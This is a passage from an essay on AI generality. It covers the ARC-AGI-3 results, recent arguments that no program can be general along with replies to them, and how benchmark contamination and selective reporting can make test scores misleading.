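A more serious worry is that companies may have trained their models on similar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could work for the grid puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a computer checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. After millions of rounds, most puzzles in a hidden set would be similar to at least one that the model had trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

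That is good evidence that Gemini's training data included the puzzles, though it doesn't show how much the practice helped. Practice is less useful for ARC-AGI-3, because its unpublished games differ from the public ones. But developers have been able to study the format since the summer of 2025, when the foundation released the first three games, and they can create as many similar games as they like. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained Astra on such games. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September could be due to a much better model, relevant practice, or both.

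Even if Astra did practise, it still had to discover the rules of each hidden game while playing, and it did so in fewer actions than people who had presumably played other video games. Practice could have taught it how to explore a strange game, but not the rules of each hidden one. The result is then very strong evidence of competence in unfamiliar games, but weak evidence of transfer to a new domain if small grid games count as a single domain. To tell whether practice explains the result, a developer would have to train one version of a model with invented games and another without them, then test both on the hidden set. No company has published such a comparison.

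### Simpler than life

Even the hardest of these games is a much simpler problem than a leaking pump. Nothing changes while the player is thinking. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and a player who goes wrong can restart the level. Every game has a solution that somebody has found in under half an hour, and the game makes it clear when the player has succeeded. No fact from outside the game can matter in ARC-AGI-3, whereas in Dreyfus's example of the horse, an allergy to goldenrod might.

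The foundation kept the games simple so that people and machines would start with similar knowledge. It doesn't claim that Astra's score amounts to AGI. Case and Danger say the ARC tests were meant to detect a bare minimum of the ability to solve new problems, and that it is a common misconception that they were meant to detect AGI. On that reading, a failure is more informative than a pass, but failures have not been very reliable evidence either. A score below 1 per cent in March was partly due to the grid format and a harness that threw away the model's reasoning, though at the time it looked like proof that models could not cope with unfamiliar rules.

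The foundation has also been open about changing the target. In 2025 it defined the distance to AGI as the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more such tasks. This is fairer than it sounds, since critics of AI have always had to look for what machines still can't do, and the foundation at least builds each test before the next model takes it. But under this definition, the only evidence that AGI has arrived is that testers have failed to find a task that rules it out.

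### The next test

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The organisers want it to measure what they call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones. The earlier tests could be scored exactly, by whether a grid was correct or a level was completed, but somebody will have to decide what counts as a new idea. Mike Tintner ran into the same difficulty when he challenged the AGI mailing list to name one new element that an algorithm had produced. The designers will need to say beforehand which ideas are old. That would be hopeless for ideas in general because the models have been trained on so much, but it may be possible in a small artificial world whose makers know everything that anyone has tried there.

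## Recent arguments that no program can be general, 2021 to 2026

As programs' test scores rose, several groups of scientists and philosophers argued that no program could be general, or that nobody could ever find one that was. If any of them is right, the scores must have an explanation other than generality. Their arguments start from different premises, and some are incompatible. One group bases its argument on the claim that living things do something no computer can do. Another assumes that human thinking is computation and argues that people could not feasibly learn the right program from data.

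### A future that does not repeat the past

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made the most sweeping claim. In a 2021 paper they argued that AI models cannot cope with real dialogue, because the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) extended the reasoning to intelligence in general and concluded that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend that conclusion against its critics. The argument is roughly this:

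1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human minds, and the surroundings they cope with, are complex systems. They evolve, they constantly exchange energy with their environment, and they have no fixed set of possible states.
3. Nobody can build an adequate model of everything a complex system does.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

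They support the third premise mainly with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one person who rolls it 6,000 times will get about the same average as 6,000 people who each roll it once.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so their combined wealth tends to grow by 5 per cent a round. But someone who keeps playing wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That makes the typical factor per round √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after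 100 rounds is about £13,000, because a few players win enormous sums. The player in the middle of the ranking has about 52 pence, and only about one player in seven has more than £100.

Machine learning adjusts a model to do well on past examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that the model will also do well on new examples assumes that old and new examples come from the same unchanging source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in the future.

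The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a two-line program models it perfectly, and anyone who knows the rule can work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith accept this about the gamble but say it does not carry over to real complex systems because, in their view, those systems lack recurring patterns. Their argument then requires both non-ergodicity and the claim that the systems a general problem-solver has to deal with contain no stable rules worth finding. That claim is hard to believe, since even leaks, which all differ, follow the rule that water runs downhill.

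A learner can succeed without a guarantee. The learner that worked out addition from two small sums would also be right about numbers in the millions, because the rule it found holds for large numbers as well as small ones.

People also learn from the past, so the argument seems to rule out human intelligence too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. This answer names the ability but doesn't explain it. They describe themselves as strict materialists, so they must think the brain does it by some physical process. If new situations share something with old ones that the brain can use, a program might be able to use it too. If they share nothing, the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the brain as to any other learner, and it should do no better than chance.

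### Does a general system need a perfect model?

Rapaport replied in 2023 to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He separated two meanings of the claim that nobody can model complex systems. It might mean that no known mathematics can model them, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Rapaport found no proof of their claim in the book, only a survey of existing methods and their failures, and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who had doubted that mathematics would advance far enough. He also pointed out that the book cites a textbook that describes complex systems as algorithmic.

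Rapaport also objected to the demand for a perfect model. A balloonist doesn't need to know what every atom of gas is doing, and would find the information distracting. People act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, so a program that did the same could still be as general as a person. It would only have to perform within the range of human ability, not copy any particular brain.

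The book had argued that even approximate models must fail, because their errors grow exponentially. This does limit forecasting, and a simulation of the atmosphere stops matching the actual weather after a couple of weeks. But the simulation still produces realistic fronts and storms. Likewise, a simulated plumber might soon act differently from the plumber it was modelled on and still be able to repair pipes.

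Rapaport thought that the language models of early 2023 only appeared to reason and understand, and he did not conclude that AGI was close. He expected progress to come from combining machine learning with hand-written knowledge. His reply shows that Landgrebe and Smith had not proved their conclusion, which could still be true.

### Networks that can fit anything

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. It states that a network with a single layer of hidden units can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, then some network can produce it.

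For example, a network with a few units can approximate the curve *x*² between 0 and 1 with a chain of straight segments, because each unit can add one bend to a line. If the segments are equal in width and meet the curve at their ends, the error is at most 0.0025 with ten segments and 0.000025 with a hundred. Outside that range, the ten-segment network continues its last segment, so at *x* = 3 it gives 4.8 instead of 9.

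Landgrebe and Smith make this point in general terms. The universal approximation theorem covers only a fixed function over a bounded range, whereas new situations keep arising outside that range. It also establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They are right about both, and the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable.

They respond to Deutsch's argument that a universal computer could simulate a brain by noting that his principle is a conjecture, which is fair, though the doubts about it have little to do with brains. They also argue that the simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and that nobody could ever measure all that. They don't claim that a complex system would be uncomputable if all this were known.

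That concession changes their argument, because if a brain would be computable given the right description, a program as general as a person exists, and the remaining question is whether people can find it. They may be right that nobody will find it by measuring particles, but no AI company is trying to find it that way, and it doesn't follow that every other method will fail.

The remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. This is true, but general intelligence doesn't require such prediction, since real brains can't do it either. If a simulated person reacted to a burst pipe as sensibly as a real person does, the simulation would be general enough.

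### New uses for a screwdriver

A different argument comes from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer a creature, for good or ill. A step offers a way up, and a locked door is an obstacle. People constantly find new affordances. Faced with a leaking ceiling, someone might wrap a cork in a rag soaked in wax, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Set out in steps, the argument is:

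1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can state all the uses of a thing in advance, and one use can't be deduced from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and rules its makers gave it, or combine them.
4. So an algorithm can't find a really new use.
5. Organisms can, so some of what they do is not computable, and no algorithm can be an AGI.

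A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be used as a paperweight or to crack open coconuts. Knowing the first use doesn't help anyone deduce the second, because the first depends on the block's weight and the second on its hard, sharp corners.

The argument resembles Dreyfus's claim that nobody can list every fact that might matter, but its conclusion is stronger, that no algorithm could do what organisms do. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives an earlier version, in which the uses of a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure can list them or search for a new one.

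That inference fails because a person who finds a new use can describe it in words, and a program can list every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. "Crack a coconut open" is 20 characters long, so it is one of about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of that length. The program would eventually print every use that anyone will ever put into words. As with the sequences of piano notes, the difficulty is picking out the few worth having. The biologists have not shown that no program can do this, and in many cases a robot could do it by trying the uses out.

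The third premise is true of a program's steps, but what a program can find depends on how its author describes the world, as it did for the robot in the wrecked warehouse. If the author describes an engine block only as a paperweight, the program can't discover that the block can crack open coconuts. If the description includes the block's shape, weight and hardness, and the program can simulate collisions, it can discover a use that nobody gave it. Roli and colleagues grant that an algorithm could find the coconut use if it had the relevant properties and rules, but they don't count the use as new, because it was already implicit in those properties and rules.

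By that standard, no proof is new, because every theorem is implicit in its axioms. A person couldn't find a new use for an engine block, because every use is implicit in the block's physics. So either solving unfamiliar problems doesn't require this kind of novelty, or people can't achieve it.

They also compare a program's world to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, all fixed by their makers. Once someone has sticky tape and a knife, no one can list all the possibilities. This again depends on the description, since a program that represents each brick as thousands of tiny cells can cut it almost anywhere. Another of their examples is a riddle whose sums make sense only if one counts the closed loops in the digits. By that rule 868 would equal 5, because each 8 has two loops and the 6 has one. A program could never find this rule if it received the digits as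 quantities, but it might if it received a picture of them.

In a more practical part of their argument, Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. They argue that it could discover that the block is hard by bumping into things at random, but it couldn't tell that hardness mattered more than, say, being able to push the block to the left. Several discoveries may have to be combined before anything works, and until then the robot gets no sign that it is making progress. This explains well why blind trial and error is hopeless, but it has less force against a robot that can use a language model trained on a great deal of text about nuts, hard edges and hitting things. Such a robot may well be recombining what other people found out, but nearly everyone who opens a coconut does that too.

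### Can a program want anything?

Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm can't recognise an opportunity because nothing matters to it. A living thing continually rebuilds and repairs itself, so some things are good for it and others bad. They think goals come from this and that programs can't have any. Jaeger (2023) makes the same contrast in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describing living systems as self-manufacturing and therefore able to set their own goals.

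Roli and colleagues supported their argument by claiming that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the history of its internal organisation. In a LessWrong forum thread, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter replied that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its weights, and that the phrase seemed to be an obscure way of saying "memory". This is a good reply to that claim, but it doesn't address the one about self-repair, since a model's weights don't maintain themselves.

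Where a goal came from, though, hardly matters for problem-solving. A cook whose employer wants a coconut opened can still notice that the engine block could crack it.

The biologists come close to conceding this. They accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", and they discuss the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of an agent from a real one by observing it. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain themselves. That may be a good reason to think that organisms are agents and programs are not. But an imitation that passes every test must also be able to open the coconut. The conclusion would then be about what the system is rather than what it can do, as with Searle's Chinese Room.

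### Learning to behave like a person

The most mathematical of the recent arguments is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They accept that human thinking may be computation, and that a suitable program may therefore exist, but they claim to have proved that finding it by learning from data would take an impossibly long time.

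They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no larger than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance, though she doesn't have to succeed every time. If a person might do any of 5 things in a situation, out of 100 possible behaviours, chance is 5 per cent. The program must beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. For situations *n* symbols long, a margin of 1/*n*² would be enough.

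The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve another problem, which computer scientists already believe has no fast solution:

1. In the other problem, one gets strings of 0s and 1s, each with the label 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which.
2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
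3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best result.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method should find one that beats guessing. If none exists, it can't. On 10,000 new strings, a guesser will nearly always score between 49 and 51 per cent, so a score of 55 would settle the matter.
5. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this other problem is intractable, on standard assumptions. So Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method.

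Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but fails careful ones.

The reasoning in these steps is valid, but the second step uses Dr Ingenia's method on strings that have nothing to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the flaw. The proof requires a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer could generate quickly, while Dr Ingenia only needs one that can learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess. The theorem shows that for every fast method there is some source it cannot learn from, but not that human behaviour is such a source.

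If the right response to each situation were a description of that situation encrypted with a good cipher, no feasible amount of data would reveal the key. But people couldn't produce those responses either, unless somebody gave them the key.

Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labelled photographs" throughout the proof would make it show that no program can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Neural networks were doing that by 2012. The altered proof would even show that no program can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

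Van Rooij and colleagues presented their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty because they had given Dr Ingenia two advantages over an actual engineer, perfect data and a very low standard of success. But they also made her task much harder by requiring her method to work on every kind of source.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does contain the hard cases, because people can carry out almost any algorithm, including a cipher, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easy if the data include the person's working, and that if the data leave out both the working and the key, the task is no longer an interesting test of human-like behaviour. A sound proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the way some learning methods suit particular kinds of data, as certain networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't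 claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and nobody else has proved it.

Children are a useful check on the theorem because they learn to behave like people partly by observing people, and it doesn't take them an astronomical time. They can do this because they start with a human brain, which already favours the right sort of guesses. It remains an open question whether engineers can give a program preferences that work as well, and the theorem doesn't address it.

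Even a corrected theorem would cover only learning to behave like people from examples of what people do. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, where the aim is a correct answer rather than a humanlike one. A system could solve unfamiliar problems in every field in ways quite unlike a person's. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeated their conclusion in a 2026 journal article. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, publicised it with her warning that scientists can't rely on AI as though it were a cheat code. That advice is sensible for psychologists who want to know how people think, whether or not the proof holds.

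### Watching is not enough

*Towards Error Centric Intelligence* (2025) takes a more moderate position. It follows Popper and Deutsch in holding that AGI is possible and that researchers need a better theory, not more data or larger models. It criticizes approaches that learn from observation alone.

A system can predict everything it observes and still be wrong about what will happen when it acts. Suppose a lamp and a bell are always on together or off together. In one world, the lamp's switch also rings the bell. In another, the bell's circuit turns on the lamp. Someone who only watches will see the same thing in both worlds, however long they watch. But if they switch on the lamp themselves, the bell will ring in the first world and stay silent in the second.

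This premise is correct, and people who study cause and effect have long accepted it. It is a good objection to the idea that predicting text must eventually produce a general problem-solver. But besides records of watching, text contains many reports of what happened when somebody did turn on the lamp. Models also act, for example by running code or by pressing a key in an ARC-AGI-3 game to test a guess about what the key does.

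The paper's other concern is mistakes that a system can't correct because the right answer lies outside the set of ideas it can consider. The learner that could add but never multiply had this problem. An agent that writes its guesses as programs is much less limited, since an ordinary programming language can express any computable rule. It may still never find the right rule, because searching a very large space is difficult. That difficulty is an old one, and no proof shows that it can't be overcome.

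### When test scores mislead

None of these arguments gives a good reason to dismiss every success in advance, though some scores deserve suspicion for unrelated reasons.

SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming, consists of 2,294 real problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own automatic checks. Developers usually quoted results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had reviewed, and the best systems were scoring around 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those results. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some of the checks rejected repairs that worked. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some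 of the official solutions, presumably because these had been in their training data.

A check that rejects good repairs understates a model's skill, and a remembered solution overstates it. The two faults are worse together, because if a check requires a detail that the problem description never mentions, a model that remembers the original repair will pass, while a better programmer who has never seen it will fail. So among the highest scores, a difference of a few points may reflect memory more than skill. The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems OpenAI had selected from those a model was failing. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole test.

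A later test, SWE-bench Pro, included code that wasn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the new problems were also longer and harder, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the models being less familiar with the code.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues detected it in multiple-choice tests by hiding one of the wrong answers and asking the model to fill it in. Some commercial models could supply the exact wording, which, unlike a right answer, can't be worked out from the question. Contamination is often harder to detect than this, and a review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method is reliable in all circumstances.

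Scores can also mislead when no answers have leaked. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to steer policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the idea to any measure that people turn into a target. For example, on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves a rating up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 20 ratings will be about 19 points too high on average, even if nobody cheats.

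All this weakens the evidence from public tests with fixed questions, especially small differences between high scores. It also weakens the evidence from popularity rankings and from tests in which one model marks another's work, since models that act as judges tend to favour long answers and those with impressive-looking citations. Landgrebe and Smith say that the audits undermine a case for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible.

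Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with unseen material will show that models can't cope with anything absent from their training. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026. The month before, GPT-6 Astra had completed nearly all the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it had to discover as it played. Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss this result and rely instead on the Tower of Hanoi experiments of 2025, which tested much older models and had other problems.

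Goodhart's law still applies somewhat to private tests such as ARC's, because developers can train models on similar material. It applies less to the new mathematical proofs, since there were no answers to leak and a computer-checked proof doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Companies can still choose which results to announce. Without a list of the problems their models failed to solve, outsiders can't work out a success rate, though they can be sure that the successes are real.
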